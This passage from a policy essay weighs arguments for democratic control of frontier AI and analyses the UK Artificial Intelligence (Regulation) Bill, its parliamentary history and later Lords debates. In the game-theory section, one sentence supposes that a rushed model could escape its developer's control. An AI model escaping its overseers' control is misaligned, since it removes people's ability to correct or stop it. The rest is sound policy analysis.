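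In *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, Wielinga and Buijsman (2024) reach a similar conclusion by drawing on the political theorist Iris Marion Young, for whom justice includes taking part in decisions about the conditions in which one acts. They also cite an experiment by Lee and colleagues (2019), in which an algorithm divided goods among members of a group. Participants thought the division fairer when they could discuss and change it, even though 80% of the groups left it as it was. Explaining how the algorithm worked did not have this effect. This suggests that people value having a say apart from its effect on the result. But Wielinga and Buijsman concede that trying out alternatives may have convinced participants that the first division was the best available. Dividing goods in a small group is also very different from regulating a frontier model.

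Robert Taylor argued in *Exit Left* (2017) that competition can also protect people from domination, because someone who can easily leave an employer or supplier is not at its mercy. This argument is reasonable for firms that buy AI from several developers, but it doesn't help the hospital, which may never have been a developer's customer and cannot escape a criminal who is one.

Pettit's argument also applies to the state. A regulator that can halt models has power over developers and their users, and if nobody can check the regulator, people are under its unchecked power instead of the developers'. Pettit thought citizens could avoid this by sharing control over their government. An election every few years gives them only a little control over a single agency, so they would also need courts and legislators to supervise it.

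### Knowledge that experts lack

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, defends democracy partly because it can produce better decisions. In *Democratic Reason* (2013) she argued that people who think differently notice different things and make different mistakes, that a large and inclusive group is likely to contain more of these differences, and that such a group can therefore decide better than a few able people who think alike. She drew on the work of the social scientist Scott Page, who used an exact result about averages:

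error of the average guess = average individual error − diversity of the guesses

The formula measures errors as squared distances from the truth, and diversity as the average squared distance of the guesses from their mean. Suppose hospitals will need 10 weeks to install a repair, and three people guess 6, 9 and 18. Their squared errors are 16, 1 and 64, which average 27. The mean guess is 11, and the squared distances of the guesses from it are 25, 4 and 49, which average 26. The squared error of the mean guess is therefore 27 − 26 = 1. This is as good as the best individual guess, and nobody had to know in advance who would guess best.

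A company's security engineers may understand an attack perfectly but not know that a small clinic updates its scanners only twice a year. *To democratize or not to democratize AI?* offers the related argument that local knowledge can make AI more effective and less harmful.

The economist Bryan Caplan objected to this kind of optimism in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007). He argued that voters often make the same mistakes, and that shared mistakes don't cancel out. If all three people had guessed four weeks, diversity would be zero and the average would be no better than any single guess. The warning also applies to a developer's staff, since they have similar training and the same employer. A varied group with relevant knowledge helps, but neither a large electorate nor a team of specialists is automatically such a group.

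Landemore's reasoning also supports wider participation in development, which can help engineers build better products. But it does not by itself show that the public should have the final decision. A company that consulted clinics, banks and small businesses thoroughly might learn everything they knew and still decide for itself.

### Himmelreich's objection to wider participation

Johannes Himmelreich's paper is the best-known attack on the whole idea. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes the demand that more people take part in more decisions about AI. Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024), in *Beyond Participatory AI*, set out his main argument in roughly this form:

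1. Public participation costs money and time and may lead to worse decisions.
2. Those costs need a justification, such as the presence of coercion, pervasive effects on people's lives, or a system of social cooperation.
3. AI does not create any of these. An algorithm that helps a court to sentence people is coercive because the court already was.
4. So the demand for broad participation in AI rests on weak grounds.

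Himmelreich adds that new forms of participation would duplicate existing institutions, use up resources in ways that cause injustice, and create their own moral blind spots. He also thinks participation is the wrong remedy for the injustices that lead people to ask for it.

Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that AI coerces people in a broader sense, because medicine, finance and the courts have adopted it so widely that nobody in a modern society can opt out. They also deny that anyone can separate a technology's effects from those of the society that uses it. Their sense of coercion is too broad to show that AI needs special treatment, because people cannot opt out of the electricity grid or the banking system either. But both of those industries have regulators with legal powers, so the comparison does favour some kind of public control.

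Himmelreich also wrote before ChatGPT's release, and his claim about pervasive effects is harder to defend for today's models than for a sentencing tool. The cyber model could harm people who have never used AI.

Himmelreich's paper offers developers little support for resisting democratic control, because he accepts that AI should be democratised and asks how. He proposes making the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic. He could consistently support a regulator that answered to Parliament while opposing a referendum on each new model.

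### Expertise and the speed of law

Plato compared democracy to a ship whose sailors fight over the helm although none of them can navigate. Jason Brennan makes a modern version of this argument in *Against Democracy* (2016), saying that people have a right to competent decisions and that voters often fail to provide them. Applied to AI, the argument is that only people who can competently judge whether a model is safe should decide, and that because few voters or legislators can, the decision should stay with the specialists, most of whom work for the developers.

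Part of this is true, because an MP cannot tell from a test report how easily a criminal could misuse the model. But how much danger to accept in return for better software is not a technical question. As the philosopher David Estlund put it, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Specialists may also want different things from everyone else. Kun cites Jakesch and colleagues (2022), who found that people who work on AI can rank values for AI differently from the general population.

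Democracies already rely on specialists to assess each drug under rules for which elected politicians are responsible. Doing the same for AI is harder, because a regulator without its own experts would have to take the developer's word about the evidence.

Zimmermann, in *How to really democratize AI*, accepts that democracies are slow and easily misinformed, but thinks control by company boards is worse. She wants to strengthen the journalists and campaigners who inform the public, which is sensible but would not help anyone decide how to respond to an urgent danger from a model. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, reject eight common sceptical arguments as misconceptions, but allow that democratisation may have drawbacks.

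One argument against democratic control is that legislation is too slow. AI changes within months and an Act can take more than a year, so a rule may be out of date before it applies and could block harmless models while missing dangerous ones. This is a good reason to keep technical thresholds out of an Act, but a poor reason to have no Act, because Parliament can decide in advance which body may stop a release and let it update the tests.

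Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of stock exchanges, which halt trading at a level fixed beforehand, so that nobody has to design a rule during a panic. The drawback, as with any framework bill, is that Parliament has less say over the detail. Delay is also harmful if criminals are about to get a similar model elsewhere, because software stays unrepaired during each week of deliberation.

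### The danger of a powerful state

In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), Friedrich Hayek argued that a millionaire neighbour, or even employer, has much less power over a person than the most junior official who can use the force of the state. The same reasoning can be applied to AI. Companies compete with one another, while a government has no rival within its borders and commands the police and army. If it also controlled the most capable models, it would have new means of surveillance and force, so it would be safer to leave the models with competing firms.

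The worry about surveillance is well supported. In an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Lazar ranks computing tools among the most sophisticated instruments of coercion ever made. Lazar's examples are face recognition, which can turn a network of cameras into a near-universal tracking system, and American immigration agents' use of mass surveillance to find undocumented migrants.

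Governments can buy AI from private companies, so private ownership does not stop the state from using it. Zimmermann notes that police in several German states use software from the American company Palantir under bland local names, HessenData in Hesse and VeRA in Bavaria, with little public debate. Without democratic control, companies and governments can combine their power.

The objection is also weaker against a regulator that can only delay a release than against a ministry that can run the model, because the regulator has far less power. But even a narrow power can grow. Officials who tested the cyber model would learn about flaws that an intelligence agency might prefer to exploit rather than repair. A minister could threaten to block a product unless the company helped with surveillance. Hayek's argument therefore doesn't rule out a public veto, but it counts against giving that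 veto to the people who most want to use the technology, or letting them exercise it in secret.

### Majorities, minorities and people abroad

Voters might also choose badly. If an advanced AI model were released to the public, most people could gain a little from better and cheaper software, while a few could suffer severe harm when criminals used the model to attack systems they relied on. If everyone voted in their own interest, the majority would choose a fast release.

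A defence of democratic control that rests only on making AI safer is always open to challenge, as Wielinga and Buijsman point out, because some other arrangement might produce better results. If voters insist on releasing a model that a cautious company would have withheld, the argument from safety favours the company. The arguments from legitimacy and freedom still favour the voters, so people who make those arguments must accept that a legitimate decision can be a mistake.

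In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Masley raises a different worry, about people who think democracy means discovering the majority's true values and organising society around them. An AI model that millions depend on could impose one group's morals on everyone else. Constitutional rights are the usual protection, and they limit the majority's powers without handing them to a company. For the cyber model, a right to equal treatment might stop a government from protecting large cities first because they have more voters.

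Rights under national law give less protection to people in other countries. A vote by Americans on an American company's model would leave out everyone in Britain, much as the company's own decision does. Democratic theorists disagree about who should have a say in such a decision. Some would include everyone it affects, which for a frontier model could mean most of humanity. Others would include only people whom the decision-maker can force to obey, which would leave out a foreign hospital that suffers an attack. Neither answer is satisfactory here, and a national institution can at best consult other governments and warn them in time.

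### Losing to rivals

Many politicians and executives give more weight to international competition than to any of these objections. They argue that a country should not restrain itself alone, because democratic control would slow its developers but not their rivals under other governments, and the country would lose security and influence to those rivals. Dario Amodei of Anthropic accepts part of this argument. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, he wrote that a perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies can slow down, and that the stronger forms of global agreement are unlikely.

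A simple model from game theory shows what the argument depends on. The invented scores below show how well one country does in each case:

| | Rival restrains itself | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country restrains itself | 3 | 0 |
| Country races | 4 | 1 |

A country scores one point more by racing, whatever its rival does. If both countries race for this reason, each scores 1, when each could have scored 3 if neither had raced. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and talking alone will not solve it.

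Now suppose that racing is dangerous even for the winner, because a hastily built model may escape its developer's control, so racing alone is worth only 2. If p is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 3p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1. Restraint is better whenever p is greater than one half. Each side would prefer to hold back if it trusted the other, and inspections could provide that trust. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to 1987, when Washington and Moscow agreed to open their missile sites to inspectors from the other side. But missiles are easier to count than AI models, which anyone can copy as files.

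Zimmermann urges journalists and campaigners to question whether there is a race that Europe must join on these terms. That challenge is useful, but scepticism doesn't settle the factual question of whether a lead in AI brings lasting military power.

Even if the argument is sound, its conclusion is about restraint, and voters in control could choose to go faster. The argument also does not support leaving the decision to companies. If releasing a model affects a country's security, the government has a better claim than a chief executive to judge whether to release it, because the government is responsible for defence and the executive is responsible for the business.

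### Who should decide on the cyber model

Each of these positions gives standing to somebody different, meaning a right to take part in the decision or to overturn it.

| Starting point | Who has standing | What remains unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to risk | Everyone the attacks could seriously harm, through representatives | How to include people abroad |
| Public justification | Whoever has proper authority and explains the decision to the public | How much to keep secret |
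| Freedom from unchecked power | The company at first, if a body that citizens control can overrule it | Who checks that body |
| Diverse knowledge | Security experts together with clinics, banks and small firms | Who decides when they disagree |
| Himmelreich's view | A public agency under democratic control | How to make the agency more democratic |
| Expertise | People who can judge the tests | Who decides how much risk is acceptable |
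| Fear of the state | The company, subject to the courts | Who protects people who aren't its customers |
| International rivalry | The national government | How to stop it from misusing the model |

Only people who fear the state above all, or who think the question is entirely one of expertise, would let the company decide alone. Most people who hold other positions would let it give evidence and propose a plan, but not make the final decision.

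They also tend to favour a limited release first, though none strictly requires it. General release helps attackers immediately, while total secrecy leaves people exposed to flaws that others may find. Seger and colleagues describe staged release, in which a developer widens access in steps and studies how people use the system before each one. That would give software firms time to fix flaws.

But limits on release can fail quickly. In 2023 Meta offered the parameters of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and someone leaked them within about a week. Google withheld the code for a technique that copies artistic styles, and one person reproduced it in 11 days. Whoever limited the release of the cyber model would therefore need to know how long the limit was likely to last, and use that time for repairs.

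### What any institution would need

Taken together, the arguments set several conditions for an institution that oversees frontier AI, whatever its legal form:

- It must be able to act before release, because nobody can recall a published model or undo an attack.
- It needs its own experts and a right to see the evidence, so that it does not depend on the company's account.
- It must give public reasons for its decisions and withhold only details that would themselves cause harm.
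- It must be independent of the developers and of the police, military and intelligence agencies that might want to use the models. Courts must be able to overturn its decisions.
- It must hear from people who would bear the risk, including minorities and people abroad, and respect rights that a majority cannot vote away.
- Elected politicians must be responsible for its rules and able to change them.

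Speed and public participation can conflict. Siddarth, in *Four Approaches to Democratizing AI*, describes a "trilemma" in which advocates of markets tend to sacrifice safety, cautious experts sacrifice participation, and advocates of participation sacrifice progress. An institution could ease the conflict by having the public and its representatives decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and who should be protected first. Officials would then apply those rules to a particular model within days or weeks, and answer to Parliament for how they did it.

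## The Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill, clause by clause

Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, has twice introduced the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill, which has nine clauses. The bill would create a public body, the AI Authority, to coordinate Britain's existing regulators, and would require ministers to place new duties on businesses that develop or use AI. It would not give anyone the power to block the release of a model.

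UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* contains the text as Holmes introduced it on 22 November 2023. The government had founded what is now AISI a few weeks earlier, but no clause mentions it.

### The AI Authority

Clause 1 requires the Secretary of State, the cabinet minister in charge, to create the AI Authority by regulations. Several of its eleven functions concern other regulators. The Authority would ensure that they take account of AI and treat it consistently, look for gaps where no regulator is responsible, coordinate a review of existing law, and judge how well the regulatory system works. It would also monitor risks across the economy, follow new technology, support trials of new products, accredit outside auditors, educate businesses and the public, and help British rules fit with foreign ones.

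Holmes explained this at second reading on 22 March 2024, according to Hansard, the official record of debates. He denied that he wanted a "huge, cumbersome regulator" and gave the example of a jobseeker whom an AI system has kept off a shortlist and who has no regulator to turn to. The Authority would find such gaps. Lord Young of Cookham wanted to keep that function even if the rest of the bill failed. He had looked through the government's AI policy for a list of all the UK's regulators and found no such list.

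The bill would give the Authority functions but few powers. It would have to "ensure" that regulators take account of AI, but no clause lets it give them orders or demand information. The bill doesn't define the "relevant regulators". When Lord Davies of Brixton asked, Holmes replied that he meant all the economic regulators and any other regulator whose sector develops or uses AI. If one of them ignored the Authority, the Authority could complain to the minister or to the press. If the minister never set up the Authority, a campaign group could ask a court to review the failure, but its case would be harder because clause 1 sets no deadline.

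### Principles and sandboxes

Clause 2 contains fourteen principles. Five come from the Conservative government's March 2023 White Paper on AI policy: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way to challenge decisions. Under others, businesses should be open about their use of AI and test it thoroughly, and AI should comply with equality law and meet the needs of poorer, older and disabled people. The last is that any burden on business should be proportionate to its benefits, with some weight given to Britain's competitiveness.

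The Authority must "have regard to" these principles, so it must consider them but can depart from them for a good reason. The clause places no duty on businesses, so a developer that skipped its safety tests would go against a principle without breaking a rule. It does not bind the existing regulators either. Viscount Camrose, the Conservative minister who replied to the debate, opposed the bill but expected the government eventually to go further than the bill on this point, by putting regulators under a statutory duty to have due regard to the government's own principles.

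Baroness Moyo, an economist, supported the bill but worried that the Authority would treat innovation as a secondary aim and become risk-averse. The proportionality principle partly addresses her concern, as does clause 3, which requires the Authority to work with regulators on sandboxes (supervised trials of new products).

A sandbox under clause 3 lets a business test a product on real customers, on a small scale and with a clear objective. The regulator helps the business protect those customers. A firm that needs a licence for the activity must get it, or register, before the trial starts. Holmes took the idea from a financial technology scheme that began in Britain in 2016. He told peers that well over fifty jurisdictions have copied it.

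The sandbox provisions use terms from financial regulation, such as "authorised firms" and "regulated activities". They suit a bank that wants to try an AI adviser on 500 customers, but not the developer of a frontier model, because training or selling one is not a regulated activity and requires no licence. A small trial also gives little protection against a model that helps with cyber attacks, since one criminal among the customers could do great damage. Sandboxes are voluntary, so a developer that stayed out of them would face no penalty.

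### Duties on businesses

Under clause 4, the Secretary of State must make regulations requiring any business that develops, deploys or uses AI to have an AI officer. The officer must ensure that the business uses AI safely, ethically and without bias, and that its data are unbiased as far as is reasonably practicable. Holmes said that someone in a start-up could combine the role with other work, but the clause does not exempt small firms. A café that uses a chatbot to answer emails would need an officer, as would OpenAI. The proportionality principle offers small firms little protection here because it binds the Authority, and the Secretary of State makes these regulations.

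Clause 4 makes the AI officer responsible for the use of AI "by the business", and it is doubtful whether that covers what millions of customers do with a frontier developer's model after release. The officer also has no power to overrule the directors. UK data protection law bars companies from dismissing their data protection officers for doing their job, but clause 4 gives AI officers no such protection.

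Clause 4 would also amend the Companies Act 2006. A company's strategic report, which its directors publish each year alongside the accounts, would have to cover the company's use of AI and the name and activities of its AI officer. This duty would apply at once, while the bill's other duties on business would first need regulations. Directors already commit an offence if they knowingly or recklessly approve a strategic report that breaks the rules, and that offence would cover the new requirements.

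However, the subsection Holmes chose to amend applies only to quoted companies, which are broadly UK companies with shares on a major stock exchange. OpenAI and Anthropic are American, and Google DeepMind's British company is a private subsidiary of Alphabet, so none of them would have to report.

Clause 5 deals with transparency, copyright and audit. The minister must make regulations with these effects:

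- Anyone involved in training AI gives the Authority a record of all the third-party data and intellectual property they used.
- They also assure the Authority that they had informed consent and complied with copyright law.
- Anyone who supplies a product or service involving AI gives customers clear health warnings and labels, and a chance to give or refuse consent in advance.
- Any business that develops, deploys or uses AI lets independent auditors, whom the Authority has accredited, examine its processes and systems.

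Clause 5 allows the required consent to be "implied (opt-out)", so a minister could assume that photographers and writers had agreed unless they objected. Lord Freyberg told peers that 74% of the 1,000 artists and their representatives in a survey were worried about companies training AI on the artists' work. He welcomed the clause but would have liked it to include a right to payment.

Other peers criticised the labels. Lord Ranger thought health warnings would undermine public confidence in AI, and Camrose said nobody had yet proved that any labelling technology worked at scale. The audit duty attracted less attention, although it matters more for frontier models. Clause 5 does not specify when an audit happens, who pays for it or who sees the result. A business that refused an audit would face a penalty only if ministers had created one.

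### Public engagement and the definition of AI

Holmes called clause 6 probably the most important in the bill. It requires the Authority to run a long-term programme of public engagement on the opportunities and risks of AI, and to consult people on how best to do this, taking into account what other countries have tried. Holmes mentioned Taiwan's "Alignment Assemblies", in which members of the public discuss how AI should behave. But the clause doesn't oblige the Authority to publish what people tell it, reply to them or change anything as a result.

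Clause 7 defines AI as technology that enables a device or software to perceive its environment through data, interpret data by automated processing "designed to approximate cognitive abilities", and make recommendations, predictions or decisions, all to serve a specific objective. The definition includes generative AI, meaning models that produce text and other content.

Holmes made the definition broad on purpose. It probably covers a spam filter as well as a frontier model. It has no threshold based on computing power, cost or dangerous abilities, so the bill never distinguishes the few companies that train the most capable models from the far larger number of businesses that use AI.

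### What the bill leaves to ministers

Clause 8 sets out how ministers would make regulations. The regulations could create offences, fees, penalties and fines, without which most of the bill's duties would be unenforceable. The table lists nine matters that the bill leaves to ministers. The affirmative procedure, unlike the negative, needs a vote in both Houses.

| Matter | Clause | Must or may the minister act? | Procedure |
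|---|---|---|---|
| Create the AI Authority | 1(1) | Must | Affirmative |
| Change its functions | 1(3) | May | Affirmative |
| Dissolve it | 1(3) | May | Affirmative, if the minister uses regulations |
| Change the principles | 2(2) | May | Affirmative |
| Redefine a sandbox | 3(3) | May | Negative |
| Require AI officers | 4(1) | Must | Negative |
| Change the officers' duties and the company reporting rule | 4(3) | May | Negative |
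| Make rules on training data, labels and audit | 5(1) | Must | Negative |
| Create offences, fees, penalties and fines | 8(2) | May | Affirmative |

Five matters fall under the affirmative procedure, which requires votes in both Houses, and four under the negative. Audit rules would also need those votes if they included a fine. The wording on dissolving the Authority is unclear because "by regulations" may apply only to changes in its functions. A minister could therefore argue that closing the Authority needs no vote in Parliament, although a court might disagree because regulations would have created it.

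The minister must consult the Authority before making the rules on AI officers, training data, labels and audit, but can change the Authority's functions or dissolve it without consulting it. For those changes, the minister need only consult people he or she considers appropriate.

Clause 8 requires a minister to lay regulations before the devolved legislatures in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, but those bodies don't get a vote. This is a weaker requirement than Holmes described when he told peers that regulations would "have to go through" them.

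### The bill applied to a dangerous model

Suppose a developer in London has trained the cyber model from the earlier example, which could attack hospitals' software, and plans to release it to everyone next month. Suppose also that Parliament has passed the bill and ministers have made all the regulations it requires.

The developer must give the Authority a record of the third-party data and intellectual property it used in training. This record doesn't show what the model can do, and the developer doesn't have to report its test results or the release date. AISI may know more if the developer has volunteered the model for testing, but the bill creates no link between AISI and the Authority.

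The developer has to let an accredited auditor in, and the auditor might discover that the developer skipped its own cyber tests. But nothing in the bill makes the developer delay release until the audit is finished, publish the findings or fix the fault. If the regulations required the findings to go to the Authority, its staff could alert the health regulators, who could tell hospitals to prepare, but none of them could stop the model's release.

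The company's AI officer might object, but the directors could overrule them. Customers would get a label and a health warning, but a hospital that wasn't a customer would get neither.

The bill gives nobody a dependable power to refuse the release of a model, though a minister might try to create one through regulations. The minister could perhaps make it an offence to release a model before an audit, but that would only delay the release until the audit was over. The minister could also try to add the licensing of models to the Authority's functions. This would be legally risky, because courts generally expect Parliament to use clear words when it allows a minister to ban products, and clause 1 is about a body that coordinates regulators.

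Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer (one who belongs to no party group), supported the bill. At second reading she quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute, a data and AI research body, which had described the government's policy as "all eyes, no hands". The description fits the AI Authority nearly as well, since it could monitor frontier models but would have little power to act on what it found.

Holmes designed the bill mainly for other problems. *8 Realities, 8 Billion Reasons to Regulate* (Holmes, 2025) matches the bill's clauses to harms that AI was already doing to people such as jobseekers, benefit claimants and scam victims. But the bill doesn't give them a right of appeal either. Although the Authority could report that rejected jobseekers had no regulator to complain to, the government or Parliament would have to provide one.

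### The case for and against a framework bill

The House of Lords Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee checks whether bills give ministers too much power. In its *4th Report of Session 2023–24* (December 2023), the committee described Holmes's bill as a framework bill and warned that ministers could "rewrite significant parts" of it, including the Authority's functions, the principles and the definition of a sandbox. Parliament would approve each of these in detail, and a minister could then replace it. The committee recommended no amendment to the bill, though it did recommend one to an asylum bill in the same report.

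They did not comment on clause 4(3), which lets a minister change wording in the Companies Act unless either House objects. A power to change an Act by regulations is called a Henry VIII power, after the king who claimed the right to make law by proclamation. This one deserves at least as much suspicion as the power to redefine a sandbox, because it lets a minister change an existing law without Parliament voting to approve the change.

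In Data Protection Report's *Artificial intelligence regulation bill* (2023), lawyers similarly complained that the bill seemed to leave important areas to the Secretary of State instead of Parliament. For example, MPs might vote for the bill because they want strict audits, and a minister might then write rules that only require a company to fill in a form every five years. MPs could not amend those rules, and voting them down would leave no audit rules at all.

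A later minister who disliked regulation could cut the AI Authority's eleven functions to one, or close the Authority, without repealing the Act. The minister would have to consult a few people and win a vote in each House. Lord Tarassenko has warned that a future government could shut AISI overnight, and he wants to make it an independent statutory body. The AI Authority would be a statutory body, but a government with a majority could still shut it within weeks.

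The main defence of framework bills is that detail in an Act soon goes out of date. Camrose used this argument against legislating at all, saying that rules made too early could prove ineffective or disproportionate, or "quickly become out of date". When Holmes introduced his bill in 2023, most people knew AI as a chatbot that answered questions. Three years later, AI agents were carrying out long software tasks on their own, and an Act with a fixed list of chatbot tests would have missed much of what they could do.

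New technology doesn't make every rule obsolete, so Parliament could decide in the Act whether the Authority exists, what evidence it can see and whether a company may refuse an auditor, and leave only the tests to regulations.

Holmes's bill defines a sandbox through five detailed conditions but covers audit in a single sentence. It also gives ministers no power to update its definition of AI, which new technology could easily make outdated.

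Governments sometimes use the same method. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* (2026) notes that the Crime and Policing Act, which received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, lets the Secretary of State amend the Online Safety Act by regulations to deal with AI. Ministers who reject a general AI bill can therefore still gain wide powers over AI through separate Acts.

### Through the Lords and back again

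Holmes came sixth in the Lords ballot at the start of the session, according to UK Parliament's *Private members' bills* (2023), which gave his bill an early place in the queue. Most peers who spoke at second reading welcomed the bill, at least in principle. The objections mostly concerned the Authority. Ranger thought no single body could do everything on the list without vast resources. Lord Vaizey preferred to rely largely on self-regulation for now.

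Baroness Stowell, who then chaired the Lords Communications and Digital Committee, opposed an AI Authority and feared that extensive rules would entrench the largest firms. She did want safety tests for the riskiest models. Lord Fairfax supported the bill and called for a well-funded AI regulator. He quoted a statement in which leading Western and Chinese scientists asked governments to register models above certain thresholds of computing power or ability. Both peers wanted measures for frontier models that the bill did not contain.

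The bill then passed quickly, with very little examination of its wording. Nobody tabled an amendment, so the House dispensed with the committee stage on 24 April 2024, as Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2024) records. Line-by-line debate might have caught some mistakes. In clause 5, for example, the rules for suppliers and audits appear under a heading about people who train AI, and the sentence is ungrammatical. Peers who write their own bills don't have the government's professional drafters.

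At third reading on 10 May, the Lords made only a privilege amendment, a formality that acknowledges the Commons' control over taxes and public spending. Hansard shows that they then passed the bill without a vote and sent it to the Commons. Camrose repeated that the government did not support it. The bill fell later that month when Parliament closed for the general election.

Holmes reintroduced the Bill on 4 March 2025. *AI Regulations for the UK?*, by the lawyer Whittaker, says the text was the same. The year in the title changed from 2024 to 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Act 2025 including establishment of AI Authority was introduced*, 2025). Fifteen months after his first attempt, Holmes had therefore not added a threshold for powerful models, said what happens to audit results or defined the relevant regulators.

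This time the bill got no further than first reading, the only stage listed in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025). The session had begun eight months before that reading, so the bills from its ballot were already ahead of this one. The bill then went almost fourteen months without a second reading. Hansard's *Wednesday 29th April 2026* (2026) records the end of the session, when the bill fell for a second time.

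### Labour's promise of binding rules

Before the 2024 election, Labour was more willing than the Conservatives to legislate. Its spokeswoman said in March that a Labour government would require safety reports from companies that develop frontier AI. In May, Lord Leong told peers that Labour would "urgently introduce binding regulation". He welcomed the principles behind Holmes's bill but did not promise to adopt it.

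After winning the election in July, Labour used its first King's Speech to commit to binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models. Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, wrote in a statement that the legislation would be "highly targeted" and would end uncertainty about regulation (Hansard, *Open Artificial Intelligence Service*). The plan was narrower than Holmes's bill because it covered only a few developers, though it could have been stricter with them.

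The legislation never came. By March 2025 the government had put regulation "very firmly on the back burner", according to Computing's *Artificial Intelligence regulation bill introduced in House of Lords*. In July 2025 the science minister, Lord Vallance, told peers that the government meant to regulate AI mostly through existing regulators, but was considering "an AI Bill that would go across" sectors and would consult on it (Hansard).

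In November 2025, Holmes asked when the consultation and the bill would appear (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence Legislation Debate*, 2025). In February 2026, Holmes complained in *The Urgent Need for UK AI Legislation* (2026) that the government had published neither. The King's Speech of May 2026 contained no AI bill.

By January 2026 Labour's policy looked much like the Conservative policy it had criticised. That month Labour ministers wrote to nineteen regulators to ask how they would enable safe innovation with AI. Conservative ministers had written to regulators in February 2024 to ask how they were dealing with AI.

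### The debate of 4 June 2026

Holmes raised the question again in the Lords on 4 June 2026, asking ministers what they thought of the case for an AI bill covering every sector (Hansard, 2026). The debate was held in Grand Committee, which sits away from the main chamber and where peers do not vote. It lasted about an hour, and many speakers had only two minutes.

Holmes argued that people meet AI in tax, benefits, health and education, and need the same basic protections in each. Lord Thomas of Cwmgiedd, a former Lord Chief Justice, agreed, saying that lawyers who use AI have to deal with confidentiality, bias, copyright and data storage, as do people in other fields. He therefore wanted one set of principles, with adjustments for each sector, and preferably one regulator. In 2024 he had put more trust in self-regulation under an independent body.

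Lord Harper, a Conservative former minister, also wanted principles in law. He proposed a short Act that would make existing regulators apply them, and he opposed a single AI regulator. He urged ministers to move fast, citing the years Parliament had spent on the Online Safety Act. Lord Markham, speaking from the Conservative front bench, thought one regulator could not cover business, health, education, defence and the media. He described AI as a "winner-takes-all world" in which Britain should not restrict itself.

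Markham's point about a single regulator is a fair reply to Thomas, but it mostly doesn't apply to Holmes's bill, which would leave the existing regulators in charge of their sectors and add a body to coordinate them. Holmes and Harper were closer than they sounded, since both would have put principles into law. Harper's version would bind the regulators, but it gives no one the job of noticing cases that fall between their remits.

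Lord Young of Acton, another Conservative, opposed a new regulator because of the cost. He argued that large companies can afford compliance departments, so red tape protects them from smaller rivals. This is a strong objection to clauses 4 and 5, which would impose the same officer and audit duties on a start-up as on Google. It is much weaker against a rule that applies only to the few developers of frontier models, because those developers are the large companies.

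Young also argued that developers have commercial reasons to be careful, and pointed out that Anthropic had sent its Mythos model to AISI for testing. Lord Watson of Invergowrie, a Labour peer who supports ControlAI, a group that campaigns for binding rules on the most powerful models, disagreed. He said Anthropic had decided not to release Mythos to the public because it was dangerous, but a company more interested in profit might decide differently. Watson had the stronger argument, because one company's caution shows that developers can behave well without a law but doesn't ensure that other companies will.

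Several peers asked why Labour had dropped its promise. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, called it "a manifesto commitment abandoned without explanation". On how to prepare a law, Lord McNally suggested that a committee of both Houses examine a draft bill first, and Baroness Harding asked for a public commission.

Baroness Lloyd of Effra, the minister, said the government wanted to regulate most AI at the point of use because AI is a general-purpose technology and each regulator understands the risks, consumers and competition in its own sector. Laws on data protection and online safety already cover some uses. She mentioned a forthcoming bill on regulation and growth that would allow sandboxes across the economy, the government's version of one of Holmes's ideas. Clement-Jones warned that ministers might use successful sandbox trials to disapply laws permanently.

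Harper noticed that Lloyd had seven minutes left and asked her why the policy had changed. Lloyd repeated the case for the new policy without explaining why ministers had given up the old one. Holmes then asked what happens in a field that has no competent regulator. Lloyd answered that regulation has to balance consistency against the needs of each sector, and that consistency doesn't always come first. That is a reasonable argument against identical rules everywhere, but it would still leave the rejected jobseeker with nobody to complain to.

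Her argument works well for a medical scanner, because medical device regulators know more about scanners than a general AI regulator would. But if a model can be used to attack hospitals, the argument is weak, because the developer may not operate in any regulated sector and criminals will not seek a regulator's approval before using the model. Lloyd said the policy applied to "most AI systems", which leaves room for exceptions, and Labour had promised in 2024 to make one for the most powerful models.

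In June 2026 she pointed instead to AISI, which had tested more than thirty models, and said its findings had led Anthropic and OpenAI to strengthen their safeguards, which neither company was legally required to do.

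## A regulator with power to halt a model

The voluntary arrangement that Lloyd described in June looked weaker by September. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not offered AISI access to its latest model, Claude Mythos 5.1. AISI's access had always depended on the goodwill of American companies, as Dacombe noted in *Britain can't ban its way to AI power* (2026). Officials suspected that it now depended on the US government too.

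That autumn two parliamentary committees and a Labour MP, Alex Sobel, called instead for legal powers to stop a dangerous AI system. An order to stop might interrupt training, block a release, limit who may use a model, or make the company withdraw it.

### One regulator for all of AI

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which Sobel chairs, found in a report on 14 September 2026 that regulation at the point of use puts more responsibility on users than on designers. It also found that regulators have no power to test a system before release or to block one whose risks they consider unacceptable.

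In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights proposes an Act that sorts AI by risk. Low-risk systems would face few duties. Systems with a high risk of harming human rights would need approval in advance, and some uses would be banned outright. Candidates for a ban include subliminal techniques and improper profiling, and the public would be consulted on the details. A single independent body would take complaints from people like the rejected jobseeker in Holmes's example, who currently has nowhere to complain. It would also monitor harm, write codes of practice and punish wrongdoing.

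Prior approval is stronger than a power to halt. A regulator that can only halt a model must notice the danger and act in time, or the model is released. Under prior approval, the company has to wait, so a slow regulator also delays harmless products, and it matters a great deal which systems need approval.

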